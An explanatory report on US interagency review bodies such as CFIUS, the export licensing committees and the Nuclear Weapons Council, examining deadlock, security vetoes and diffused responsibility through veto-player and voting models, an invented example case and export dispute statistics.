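# Deadlock, security vetoes and unclear responsibility in reviews shared by civilian and security agencies

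## What is a hybrid review body, and how does it reach a decision?

A hybrid review body is a standing arrangement in which civilian and security agencies jointly decide individual cases. A case might be a foreign company's bid for an American manufacturer, a shipment of machine tools to a buyer abroad, or the next stage of work on a nuclear warhead. Since 2026, US agencies have also divided some decisions about powerful AI models among themselves. Agencies consult each other constantly, mostly informally, but a hybrid review body has fixed members, a procedure and a steady supply of cases. Usually one member, the lead department, chairs the review, signs the decision and carries it out.

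Governments build these bodies mainly because no single agency knows enough. Mi-Yong Kim, who from 2015 to 2021 chaired the committee that handles disputes over export licences, describes the division of knowledge in the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Commerce Department officials can tell whether a foreign competitor sells a substitute for the product. If one does, and the licence is refused, the American exporter loses a sale and the buyer can still get the substitute. Defense officials look at what the product would add to a foreign military, Energy officials at its nuclear uses, and State Department officials at relations with the country concerned. In reviews of foreign takeovers, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, has 30 days to analyse the threat. Under the U.S. Code, the Director has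 no vote or policy role, so other officials decide how to respond to the threat.

The joint council for nuclear weapons arose instead from concerns about civilian control and money. According to *Nuclear Weapons Council*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, Congress placed atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946 and gave the military a liaison committee. In 1984 a majority of the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the Defense Department to pay for the Energy Department's warhead work, so that military planners would count the full cost of what they ordered. Other senators feared this would weaken civilian control. A presidential task group proposed a senior joint council in 1985, and Congress created one in 1986.

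### Three American examples

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign takeovers of American businesses for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee, which has eight other regular members: the heads of the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and of two White House offices, one for trade and one for science and technology. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for cases about farmland and food, and the Secretary of Labor and the intelligence director sit without a vote. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes and to land purchases near military sites (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Treasury is the lead department, but for each case it also names a "lead agency" from among the members. That agency negotiates and monitors any mitigation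 agreement, which sets conditions that a company accepts so that a risky transaction can go ahead. An agency other than the Treasury may therefore enforce the result.

Companies need a licence to export certain sensitive goods and technology from the United States. The Commerce Department is the lead department because its Bureau of Industry and Security receives the applications and issues or refuses the licences. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) established the review procedure. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each may tell the Bureau that it does not need to see certain types. If the four departments disagree about an application, it goes to an Operating Committee on which they all sit. Intelligence officials can attend the committee's meetings but do not vote.

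The Nuclear Weapons Council brings together the Defense Department and the Energy Department. Defense sets the military requirements for warheads and operates the missiles and aircraft that carry them, while Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration develops and maintains the warheads. Five of the council's six members come from Defense: three under secretaries, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of the nuclear forces. The sixth heads the nuclear administration. A Defense under secretary normally chairs the council, so Defense is formally the lead department. The Energy member presides when a matter is mainly Energy's concern, but under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council* a majority of the council decides when that is so, and Defense always has the majority. The council's subjects include the size of the stockpile, the design and schedule of warhead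 programmes, and the nuclear administration's budget. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that a law of December 2025 added the armed services' own plans and budgets. But officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the council cannot direct the work of either department, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Council* (2015).

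### The rules that set them apart

Hybrid review bodies have different rules on who may object, how votes count, how long members have to decide, what happens if they reach no decision, and who settles disputes.

| Rule | CFIUS | Export licences | Nuclear Weapons Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Any member; one objection forces an investigation | Defense, Energy or State, with legal reasons, within 30 days | Any member |
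| How votes count | Consensus | Committee chair decides; majority vote on appeal | Consensus, by custom |
| Deadline | 90 days, exceptionally 105, then 15 for the President | 90 days, with pauses | None for most decisions |
| Default outcome | Deal may go ahead, but without protection from later review | No licence, so no export | Programme stays in its current phase |
| Who settles disputes | The President | Two higher committees, then the President | Nobody named in the statute |

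An objection matters most when it amounts to a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support, whether by formal right or by delay. No CFIUS member has a formal right to block a deal. But under the White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008), a single member who tells the chair that a threat remains can force a full investigation, which can delay the deal by another month and a half. Objecting to an export takes more work. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a department must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it does not do so within 30 days, the Bureau treats it as having no objection.

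A hybrid review body may decide by consensus, by majority vote or by leaving the decision to its chair. Consensus gives each member something close to a veto. No single member has that power under majority voting, and only the chair has it when the chair decides alone. In ordinary export disputes, the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce civil servant, hears the departments and then rules. Clinton's order does not explain why, but Kim understands the aim as keeping politics out, because civil servants at that level apply written rules to facts and the chair is supposed to act like a neutral judge. Appeals go to more senior officials, who vote. Congress has also allowed the Operating Committee itself to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, which the U.S. Code lists as the hot sections of jet engines, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology".

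CFIUS is harder to classify. Its statute has a procedure for "failure to reach consensus", under which members who prefer a different course must justify it in writing, but it sets no number of votes needed for a decision. A 1988 order, preserved in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, required the chairman to send the differing views to the President if an investigation ended without a unanimous recommendation. The 2008 order loosened this trigger to a committee "unable to reach a decision", which appears to allow the committee to act over a dissent. Clearing a deal over a security objection is still difficult, because officials from the Treasury and the lead agency must certify to Congress that the committee has found no unresolved security concerns. The Nuclear Weapons Council also works towards consensus, though the Department of Defense concedes that it does not always get there.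 Congress left the council to write its own procedures, and the statute requires a majority vote only for choosing who presides.

CFIUS has the tightest deadlines, at least on paper. The clock starts on the next business day after the Treasury accepts a company's notice as complete and passes it to the members. They have 45 days for a review and 45 more if they open an investigation. In extraordinary circumstances, the Treasury can add 15 days at the lead agency's request. If the case then goes to the President, the President has 15 days to announce a decision, so the limits add up to at most 120 days. A case can still take longer, because the clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government, and because companies may, with the committee's approval, withdraw their notice and file again, which starts a new review. The limit for export applications is 90 days from registration, excluding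 time spent checking the foreign buyer, obtaining assurances from its government, or negotiating changes that the applicant has agreed to discuss. The Nuclear Weapons Council must meet at least every three months, and some of its reports to Congress have due dates, but its decisions on warhead programmes have no general time limit.

Deadlock here means that a body has failed to reach a decision under its own rules within the time allowed. An export application still unresolved after 90 days, not counting pauses, is clearly deadlocked. When a warhead decision has gone unresolved for a year, an outsider can't tell from the rules whether it is deadlocked or just slow.

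The default outcome is what happens to a deal, export or release if the body decides nothing. An export does not go ahead, because a company may not ship without a required licence. If a reviewing department does not respond, it has in effect consented, but if the Bureau does not respond, the exporter still has no licence. GAO found that a warhead refurbishment also needs approval, in this case from the council, before full-scale production can begin. A takeover can go ahead by default, because only the President can prohibit one, although the committee can suspend it during the review. But a buyer who completes the purchase without clearance has no "safe harbour", the protection against a later review that comes with a favourable decision. The committee could open the case years afterwards, and the President could send the Attorney General to court to make the buyer sell. Cautious buyers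 and their banks therefore probably treat an undecided case as a refusal.

Escalation means sending a disputed case to more senior officials, and in the end to the President. A department that loses an export dispute can appeal step by step. An official appointed by the President with the Senate's consent must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later one. If the members of CFIUS cannot decide, the case goes directly to the President, as it did over Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in December 2024. Unusually, Congress has barred the courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. The Nuclear Weapons Council's statute does not name anyone to receive disputed cases, though the two secretaries and then the President rank above the council's members. However, if a member disagrees with an assessment of the nuclear budget, the council's report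 to Congress must include that member's written reasons.

### Three charges, and one invented case

Critics say that sharing a decision between civilian and security agencies produces deadlock or weak compromises, lets trade or political aims pass as security objections, and leaves nobody answerable when things go wrong. All three complaints are hard to check, partly because so little of the work is public. CFIUS does not confirm that a company has filed a notice, and the law keeps the filings confidential. An exporter learns the decision on its application but, as Kim writes, not what each department said about it.

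Suppose a Norwegian company offers to buy Harlan Optics, a fictional Ohio firm that makes lenses for hospital scanners and military drones. Commerce officials like the deal because the buyer has promised a new factory. Defense officials worry that engineers in Oslo could open the drone drawings. An American rival also wants to buy Harlan, and its owners have friends in the White House.

If the committee deadlocked, ninety days would pass without a decision. The companies would announce that they had withdrawn their notice and filed again, and Harlan's customers would start asking whether it would still exist next year. If the committee instead reached a weak compromise, it would clear the purchase with a mitigation agreement, and the press release would mention "robust safeguards". An outsider who never saw the agreement could not tell it from a good one. Suppose the safeguards are only staff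 training and an annual letter, and the drawings stay on a shared server. Defense wanted a separate server, but the committee must approve any conditions before the lead agency negotiates them, and Commerce would not go beyond training. This would be a lowest-common-denominator decision, one that goes only as far as the member least willing to change things will accept.

Alternatively, the President blocks the sale, and two months later the American rival buys Harlan at a lower price. The order cites credible evidence that the Norwegian buyer might harm national security, which is the finding the statute requires, but gives no details. Its wording would be the same whether the real reason was the drone drawings or the rival's lobbying. If it was the lobbying, this was a pretextual security veto, meaning a block justified by security but made for another reason, such as trade or politics.

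In the last version, the Norwegians get Harlan, and three years later the lens design turns up in another country's drones. Treasury officials say Defense was the lead agency and was responsible for monitoring the agreement. Defense officials reply that they asked for a separate server and the committee turned them down. Commerce officials cite the intelligence analysis, which rated the threat as low, and the intelligence director's staff point out that the director had no vote. The two officials who signed the certificate clearing the deal have both left the government. This is diffused responsibility, in which several agencies share a task and none can be held to account for its failure.

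## When should a shared veto produce deadlock or weak decisions?

In the invented Harlan case, the committee's safeguards went no further than staff training because Commerce would accept nothing more. Giving several agencies a veto does not always weaken decisions in this way. Political scientists and economists have worked out when to expect it, and much depends on what happens if the agencies fail to agree.

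### What three agencies can agree on

The best-known model of shared vetoes comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) uses the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Each veto player has a favourite policy and likes other policies less the further they lie from it. A proposal can replace the current policy only if every veto player prefers it. Tsebelis calls the set of such proposals the "winset". A small winset rules out large changes, and an empty one rules out any change. Tsebelis was writing about presidents, parliaments and parties, but the reasoning also applies to government departments.

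Suppose three departments must agree on how strictly to control exports of a machine tool, on a scale from 0 (no control) to 10 (a complete ban). Commerce prefers 2, State 5 and Defense 8, and of any two rules, each department favours the one nearer to its own number.

If the rule now in force is 5, no change wins unanimous support. Commerce would accept only a looser rule and Defense only a stricter one, while State already has what it wants. The veto does no harm here, because a majority vote would also leave the rule at 5. Two of the three departments would oppose any move, whether up or down.

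The veto matters if the current rule is 3. State and Defense both want to raise it, and under majority voting they could move it to 5, but Commerce prefers 2 and vetoes the increase. No rule from 2 to 8 can be changed, because any change would move it further from either Commerce's preferred 2 or Defense's preferred 8.

Now suppose there is no control at all, so the rule is 0. All three departments want some control, but they can agree only on a rule of up to 4. Commerce's favourite is 2, which is equally far from 0 and 4, so Commerce would rather have no control than a rule above 4. State and Defense would both prefer 5, but Commerce would veto it, and the result is a lowest-common-denominator decision.

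Which policy between 0 and 4 the departments agree on depends on who drafts the proposal. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the policy it likes best among those the others would accept. If Commerce drafts the rule, it proposes 2, and the other two accept because 2 is better than nothing. If Defense drafts it, it proposes just under 4. The power to draft, which often belongs to the lead department, can therefore nearly double the strictness of the result even when every department's preferences stay the same.

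A veto can also keep a rule too strict. Suppose the default is a complete ban, which stays in place until all three departments agree to relax it. Defense, whose favourite is 8, is as far from 6 as from the ban at 10, so it refuses anything below 6. Commerce and State would both prefer 5 to any rule that Defense will accept. The departments hold the same views as when the default was no control, but Defense's veto now keeps the rule at 6 or above, where Commerce's veto had kept it at 4 or below.

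A worse starting point can make agreement easier. The departments can move as high as 4 from 0, but only as high as 3 from 1, and they cannot move at all from 2. A mildly unsatisfactory rule may therefore last longer than a terrible one, because some department is more likely to like it.

Tsebelis proves that adding a veto player never makes change easier, but it may make no difference. In this example, State's veto has no effect because its favourite lies between those of Commerce and Defense, so it would accept any change they both accept. Tsebelis calls State "absorbed". Adding a fourth department with a favourite of 6 would also change nothing, but adding one with a favourite of 1 would cut the highest agreed rule from 4 to 2 when the default is no control. In a committee as large as CFIUS, which has nine regular members, the distance between the two most extreme members should matter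 more than the number of agencies, which critics often point to.

When a policy has several parts, a department whose offices disagree can be easier to persuade than a united one, because different proposals can win different majorities within the department.

Tsebelis does not treat difficulty of change as a fault, since whether it benefits people depends on whether they like the current rule. Applying the model is the harder problem, because real departments don't publish their preferred numbers. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, counts specifying preferences among the main difficulties of such research. If an analyst infers from Defense's veto of 5 that it wanted 8, the model does not explain the veto.

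### Why an outdated rule can survive

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) asks why the European Community kept a farm policy that almost everyone regarded as a failure. High guaranteed prices had encouraged farmers to produce more than people would buy. Consumers paid those prices and, as taxpayers, also paid to store and dispose of the surplus. Scharpf attributes the policy's survival to the fact that national governments made the Community's decisions themselves and had to agree unanimously on important matters.

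Unanimity looks attractive when governments first decide to cooperate. If they fail to agree, each goes on acting alone, so none will sign unless the joint policy is an improvement. But once the policy exists, failure to agree leaves it in place. A single satisfied member can then block any change, even if conditions have changed so much that the policy no longer serves its original purpose.

The machine-tool rule could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the rule is set at 5 when foreign firms start selling an equally good tool, so control achieves less. Every department lowers its preferred strictness by two points, to 0 for Commerce, 3 for State and 6 for Defense. Yet the rule stays at 5, because Defense still prefers 5 to anything looser.

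Scharpf thinks the trouble depends on both unanimity and whether the members are "bargaining" or "problem-solving". In bargaining, each member rejects any proposal that would leave it worse off than it is now. In problem-solving, members look for the best way to reach a common goal and treat who gains or loses as a separate question. Scharpf expects problem-solving to be fragile because it depends on trust, and an honest disagreement can easily look like selfishness. When that happens, members tend to return to bargaining.

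Bargainers can still reach agreement by paying for it. In an earlier study of programmes that West Germany's federal government ran jointly with the states, Scharpf found that the federal government often had to buy consent by strengthening the states' finances. The federal share of total tax revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983. When declining industrial areas needed aid, the federal government had to find extra money because no region already receiving aid would accept less.

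Payment does not work when nobody can put a price on the loss, such as Scharpf's examples of threats to a government's autonomy or to an agency's established routines. It also works badly when a change has definite costs but vague benefits. Security disputes can have both problems. Commerce can estimate the sales an exporter would lose, but Defense usually cannot say what a slightly lower chance of leaked drone drawings is worth, or what it would accept instead.

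Scharpf calls the arrangement a trap partly because changing the voting rules requires approval from the members who would lose their vetoes, so they can block reform. Scharpf therefore doubted that the Community's 1986 reform, which allowed more majority voting, would make much difference in practice. That looks too pessimistic in hindsight. Governments had unanimously agreed to give up some of their vetoes, and Tsebelis credits the new voting rules with hundreds of pieces of legislation and the completion of the single European market within five years.

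Scharpf said the theory does not cover one-off decisions or groups that members can easily leave. It also does not fully apply where a majority, a superior or one dominant member could impose a solution, because that possibility helps keep everyone cooperative. The trap therefore fits a single CFIUS review poorly, since each deal is new and the President can decide it. It fits a standing list of controlled goods much better, because the old list stays in force if the agencies cannot agree on a new one, even as technology changes.

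### Which mistakes a veto prevents

So far the departments have disagreed because they want different things. They might also share the goal of stopping dangerous cases and letting safe ones through, but sometimes misjudge which is which. People reject some good projects and accept some bad ones, and the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz show in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers changes how these errors combine.

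Requiring a project to pass two reviewers in turn stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Giving a rejected project a second chance with another reviewer lets more good projects through, but also more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this is true wherever one draws the line between good and bad. A shared veto works like the first arrangement, because every agency must approve the case.

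*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees in which every member evaluates every project. Suppose each of *n* members approves a certain kind of case with probability *p*, and the committee needs *k* approvals. If the members err independently, the chance that the committee approves is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) over every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

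Suppose three agencies each pass a dangerous case 20 per cent of the time and reject a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If all three must approve and their errors are independent, a dangerous case gets through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. A safe case gets through 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, of the time, so the committee rejects 27.1 per cent of safe cases. The last two rows of the table show the results when the agencies' errors are partly shared, as explained below.

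| Approvals needed | Dangerous cases passed | Safe cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three, errors partly shared | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All three, errors partly shared | 10.1% | 19.2% |

Whether to require unanimity depends on how common dangerous cases are and how much harm they do. Compared with majority rule, unanimity stops about 10 more of every 100 dangerous cases but also rejects about 24 more of every 100 safe ones. If half of all cases are dangerous, unanimity is better when passing a dangerous case is at least 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a safe one. If only one case in ten is dangerous, it must be about 23 times as harmful. A ratio that high may be reasonable for parts of a nuclear weapon but is less plausible for most hospital lenses.

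Sah and Stiglitz find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but not one more for every member it adds. A unanimity rule that suits three agencies may therefore be much too strict for nine. At the error rates above, nine agencies that must all approve would reject 61 per cent of safe cases.

All of this assumes that the agencies make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they read the same intelligence. In a CFIUS case, for example, they all receive the intelligence director's analysis of the threat. Suppose that in 10 per cent of dangerous cases a shared report misses the danger and all three agencies approve. In the rest they err independently, at a rate that means each agency still misses 20 per cent of dangerous cases overall. Unanimity now lets through 10.1 per cent of dangerous cases, more than twelve times as many as when all errors were independent.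 Majority rule lets through 13.1 per cent, so giving every agency a veto adds very little safety. If half of each agency's false alarms also come from shared reports, unanimity still rejects 19.2 per cent of safe cases, compared with 5.8 per cent under majority rule. If the agencies simply repeated the report, three approvals would be no more reliable than one.

A veto is most useful to an agency that can see a risk the others cannot, and adds least when all the agencies are working from the same report. The members of Sah and Stiglitz's committees are all equally good at judging the same project, but real agencies know different things. For example, a danger might be recognisable only to Energy's nuclear specialists, who catch it 80 per cent of the time. The other two agencies see nothing wrong and each approve 90 per cent of the time, as they would any safe case. Majority rule would then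 let 85 per cent of these dangerous cases pass, because the other two agencies would usually outvote Energy, while unanimity would let 16 per cent pass.

### Would the agencies vote on what they know?

These calculations also assume that an agency will vote against a case it finds worrying. The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) question the equivalent assumption about jurors in *Convicting the Innocent*. They argue that requiring unanimity, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, can give jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence. The rule can then produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows.

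Their argument begins with a juror who thinks the defendant is probably innocent. If conviction requires unanimity, that juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else has voted to convict. In that case, the others have probably seen signs of guilt. A juror who wants the right verdict should take this into account, and may vote to convict too. If all jurors think this way, a unanimous conviction is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

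In a hybrid review body, approving a case corresponds to convicting a defendant, because approval needs everyone's consent. In the earlier example of three agencies with independent errors, suppose that half of all cases are dangerous and that the agencies consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. If Defense finds something worrying, its objection matters only if Commerce and State have both approved, and their approvals are evidence that the case is safe. When Defense weighs those approvals against its own warning, the odds are still about 2.5 to 1 that the case is safe, so it would do better to approve.

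The agencies cannot all ignore their warnings all the time, because their approvals would then carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, where no agency could do better by changing only its own behaviour, each agency approves about 15 per cent of the cases that worry it. Compared with rejecting every such case, this raises the share of dangerous cases approved from 0.8 to 3.4 per cent but lowers the share of safe cases rejected only from 27.1 to 23.3 per cent.

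The problem grows with the number of agencies. With nine, each would approve about 68 per cent of the cases that its own evidence suggested were dangerous. The committee would pass 7.2 per cent of dangerous cases and still reject 25 per cent of safe ones. A rule that required six approvals out of nine would pass 0.3 per cent of dangerous cases and reject 0.8 per cent of safe ones, and no agency would gain by voting against its own evidence.

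This reasoning is weaker when the stakes are very unequal. Defense was tempted to approve at odds of 2.5 to 1, which is also the ratio of harms at which unanimity becomes better than majority rule for three agencies. If wrongly passing a dangerous case is more than 2.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a safe one, Defense should object, and unanimity is also the better rule. So, at least among agencies that agree about the stakes, an agency is tempted to suppress a warning when the veto was already too strict.

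Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way by setting up small juries in a laboratory. A computer chose at random between two jars of coloured balls, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. In each jar, seven of the ten balls had that jar's colour. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, so its colour indicated the correct jar 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted on which jar the computer had chosen. Groups had three or six members and decided by majority or unanimity, and some took a straw poll first.

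Under a unanimity rule with no straw poll, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that participants who saw an "innocent" ball would vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent of the time in groups of six. Guarnaschelli and colleagues observed 36 and 48 per cent in their experiment. Participants therefore voted against their own evidence, and more often in larger groups, although the increase was smaller than predicted.

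The group verdicts fit the theory less well. In the working-paper version of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) report that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the prediction. Part of the reason is that jurors who drew an "innocent" ball voted to convict less often than predicted. If six jurors vote to convict 65 per cent of the time on an "innocent" ball and always on a "guilty" one, they convict an innocent defendant about 19 per cent of the time. At the observed rate of 48 per cent, they do so about 7 per cent of the time. People also make careless choices, and under unanimity a single stray vote for acquittal prevents a conviction. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they have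 more to lose.

This is mildly reassuring for review bodies worried about dangerous approvals, because one dissenting official can still stop a case that the others have talked themselves into approving. But the same official can block a safe case just as easily. The participants were also only guessing the colour of a jar, with no department to defend or minister to brief, so officials in a real review may behave differently.

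Discussion may solve much of the problem. *Convicting the Innocent* models jurors who vote without sharing what they know, and it treats any failure to agree as an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Hybrid review bodies have similar features. Their members discuss cases at length, and a failure to agree often leads to a longer investigation or an appeal, which is closer to a mistrial than to an acquittal. But discussion helps only if the agencies report honestly what they know, and an agency that wants a stricter policy than the others has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

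### Where trouble is likely, and what the models leave out

Tsebelis's model predicts the most deadlock where the members' preferred outcomes are far apart and the default lies between them. It predicts weak decisions where everyone wants to change the default, but one member wants much less change than the rest. Scharpf adds that these problems should get worse over time, especially if nobody can overrule the members and they have started to treat each decision as a trade.

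Of the three American bodies, the Nuclear Weapons Council comes closest to this description, because it customarily decides by consensus and has no one named to settle disputes. Export licensing fits less well, because no other department has a veto in Tsebelis's sense as long as the Operating Committee's chair decides. Complaints there are likely to be more about which way the chair leans than about deadlock.

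CFIUS is harder to predict, because its default on paper may differ from the one in practice. If an undecided deal really would go ahead, the member friendliest to it should set the limit on safeguards, as Commerce did for Harlan. If the buyer would give up instead, the most cautious member has the stronger hand, and the result could be excessive conditions or an abandoned deal. (A later section looks at what real mitigation agreements contain.)

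The error models predict that a veto will reject many safe cases for little benefit when dangerous cases are rare, the committee is large and everyone relies on the same intelligence. Distorted voting is most likely when, in addition to these conditions, the agencies hardly talk to each other and a failed vote is final.

The basic models don't account for the same officials dealing with each other repeatedly. An official who gives way on one licence can expect a favour on another, and one who blocks everything will find colleagues less helpful. Repeated dealings are therefore one plausible answer to the question in König and Junge's (2010) title, *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* But they can also make members too polite. Scharpf found that the German governments tended to avoid conflict by not interfering in one another's affairs. Security reviewers who did the same could leave a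 real danger unmentioned. Officials may also care about who will be blamed if a case goes wrong, which is a separate problem from whether they judge it correctly.

Agencies can change a rule that seems deadlocked by trading concessions on another rule. Suppose that controls on drone parts and on scanner parts are both set at 5. Defense cares three times as much about drones as about scanners, and Commerce the other way round. If they raise the drone rule to 7 and lower the scanner rule to 3, both agencies are better off. State, whose veto did not matter when there was only one rule, now loses on both rules and will want something in return. Such deals let the agencies act, but they can also make the treatment of one exporter depend on a dispute about another.

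Members can also sometimes get around a veto. Tsebelis describes how the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances proposed by a right-wing majority. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. An American department that loses in one committee might similarly ask Congress or the White House to act.

A president who can overrule the agencies changes the default. Suppose all three departments expect the President to settle the machine-tool dispute at 6. They will then get 6 if they fail to agree, whatever the formal default is, and no other rule would suit all of them better. If an appeal also takes time and damages goodwill, and each department considers that loss equal to, say, one point on the scale, they have a reason to settle. Commerce would then accept any rule up to 7, Defense would accept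 any rule from 5 up, and State would accept any rule from 5 to 7.

This works only if both departments expect the President to make roughly the same decision. Suppose Commerce thinks the President will choose 3 and will accept nothing above 4, while Defense thinks the President will choose 8 and will accept nothing below 7. Each then expects to do better by appealing than by conceding, so the dispute goes to the White House.

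## How often do agencies disagree over export licences, and who prevails?

American companies file tens of thousands of applications each year to export sensitive goods and technology, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State agree on nearly all of them. The rest go to a series of increasingly senior committees under President Clinton's Executive Order 12981. Critics complain less about deadlock in these committees than about how often Commerce prevails.

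### Ninety days from bottom to top

Suppose an American firm applies to sell a machine tool to a factory in India, and Defense officials suspect that the factory makes missile parts. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to approve the sale. The table shows how long the dispute can take under BIS's licensing regulation, *Part 750*, if nothing pauses the deadlines.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
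|---|---|---|---|
| First check | The Bureau | 9 days | 9 |
| Agency review | Defense, Energy and State each recommend | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, alone | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The President | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision | 90 for the appeal |

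The steps add up to exactly the 90 days allowed. But the President has no deadline, so a case that reached that level could take longer even without a pause. The limits at the lower stages may also be less strict than they appear, since BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as the average time for the chair's decision.

At the lowest level, the chair, a Commerce employee, can rule against all four departments. The departments can vote to overturn the ruling in the Advisory Committee, where an assistant secretary of Commerce presides. In the Bass, Berry & Sims article, the former chair Mi-Yong Kim explains that a tie leaves the chair's ruling in place. If the chair approves the machine tool and Commerce supports the ruling, Defense needs both Energy and State to overturn it. If the chair refuses, Commerce likewise needs two allies.

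The Export Administration Review Board consists of the heads of the four departments and is chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, who can call a meeting on a case even if no department has appealed. In practice, cases rarely reach the board. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements* (1999) reports that 20 cases went to the board in fiscal year 1991 but only one did in the next seven years, and the board never met to discuss it.

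The chair may have to share the decision on the few subjects that the Operating Committee can vote on. Clinton's order required a vote on jet-engine hot sections and communication satellites. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reproduced in FindLaw's *Review of interagency dispute resolution process*, added "emerging or foundational technology", but its text permits a vote without requiring one. By September 2023 the Bureau had identified only 46 technologies in this new category, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

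### How many applications cause a dispute?

Kim estimates that about 1 per cent of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions to the Advisory Committee. In fiscal year 2023, the Bureau processed 37,943 applications, of which 614 went to the Operating Committee and 45 to the Advisory Committee. At Kim's rates, the numbers would have been about 380 and between 19 and 38.

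The table shows these alongside the figures in BIS's *2022 Annual Report* and the inspectors' counts from the 1990s. The older figures are for applications received rather than processed.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Reached the Operating Committee | Went on to the Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 33,118 | 169 (0.5%) | 89 (53% of disputes) |
| 1995 | 9,988 | 161 (1.6%) | 68 (42%) |
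| 1998 | 10,696 | 766 (7.2%) | 34 (4%) |
| 2022 | 40,765 | 446 (1.1%) | 33 (7%) |
| 2023 | 37,943 | 614 (1.6%) | 45 (7%) |

Kim's figure of 1 per cent fits 2022 well but is far too low for the late 1990s. The earlier peak is probably due to Clinton's order, which gave the other departments the right to see any application. Commerce referred 53 per cent of applications to them in fiscal year 1995 and 85 per cent in 1998, and officials can object only to applications they have seen. The dispute rate therefore partly reflects how widely Commerce circulates applications.

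Vague rules also cause disputes. Companies needed no licence to send lower-level technology to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei until 2019, or to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC until 2020. In 2020 the Bureau also widened its controls on foreign military users and extended the Huawei controls to goods made abroad with American tools. According to Kim, the new rules did not make clear which applications officials should approve, and the committees had to deal with a "massive number" of cases. Many of the disputes were about what the policy was. The Advisory Committee is supposed to answer such questions in a way that guides later decisions, but Kim writes that the committees treated some cases as one-offs.

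GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials from the reviewing departments had at times recommended refusing a licence because a formal dispute would force everyone to share what they knew. For example, the Bureau writes reports on whether foreign buyers are genuine, but keeps them on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers cannot wait indefinitely for a report, because they have only 30 days to object. Some of the 614 disputes in 2023 may therefore have started because a department lacked a document, though the number is unknown.

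The counts also leave out disagreements that officials settle among themselves before the 30 days are up. There is no recent figure showing whether the rate is rising or falling. The main text of BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives the number of applications but not the number of disputes.

### Who wins?

The best public evidence is more than 25 years old. For their 1999 report, the inspectors examined 26 of the 266 cases that had reached the Operating Committee in the first half of 1998. The departments had settled three of these before the meeting. The chair approved 20 with conditions and refused three. Defense had voted to refuse 14 of the 20 that the chair approved, but appealed only two. Commerce's licensing bureau had wanted to approve two of the three exports that the chair refused.

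Both sides can cite these figures. Defense was on the losing side in most of the approvals, as critics would expect. But the inspectors also found that departments often changed their positions once they had all the information, and that a department that still voted no often helped write the licence conditions. Defense may have dropped 12 of its 14 objections because the conditions satisfied it.

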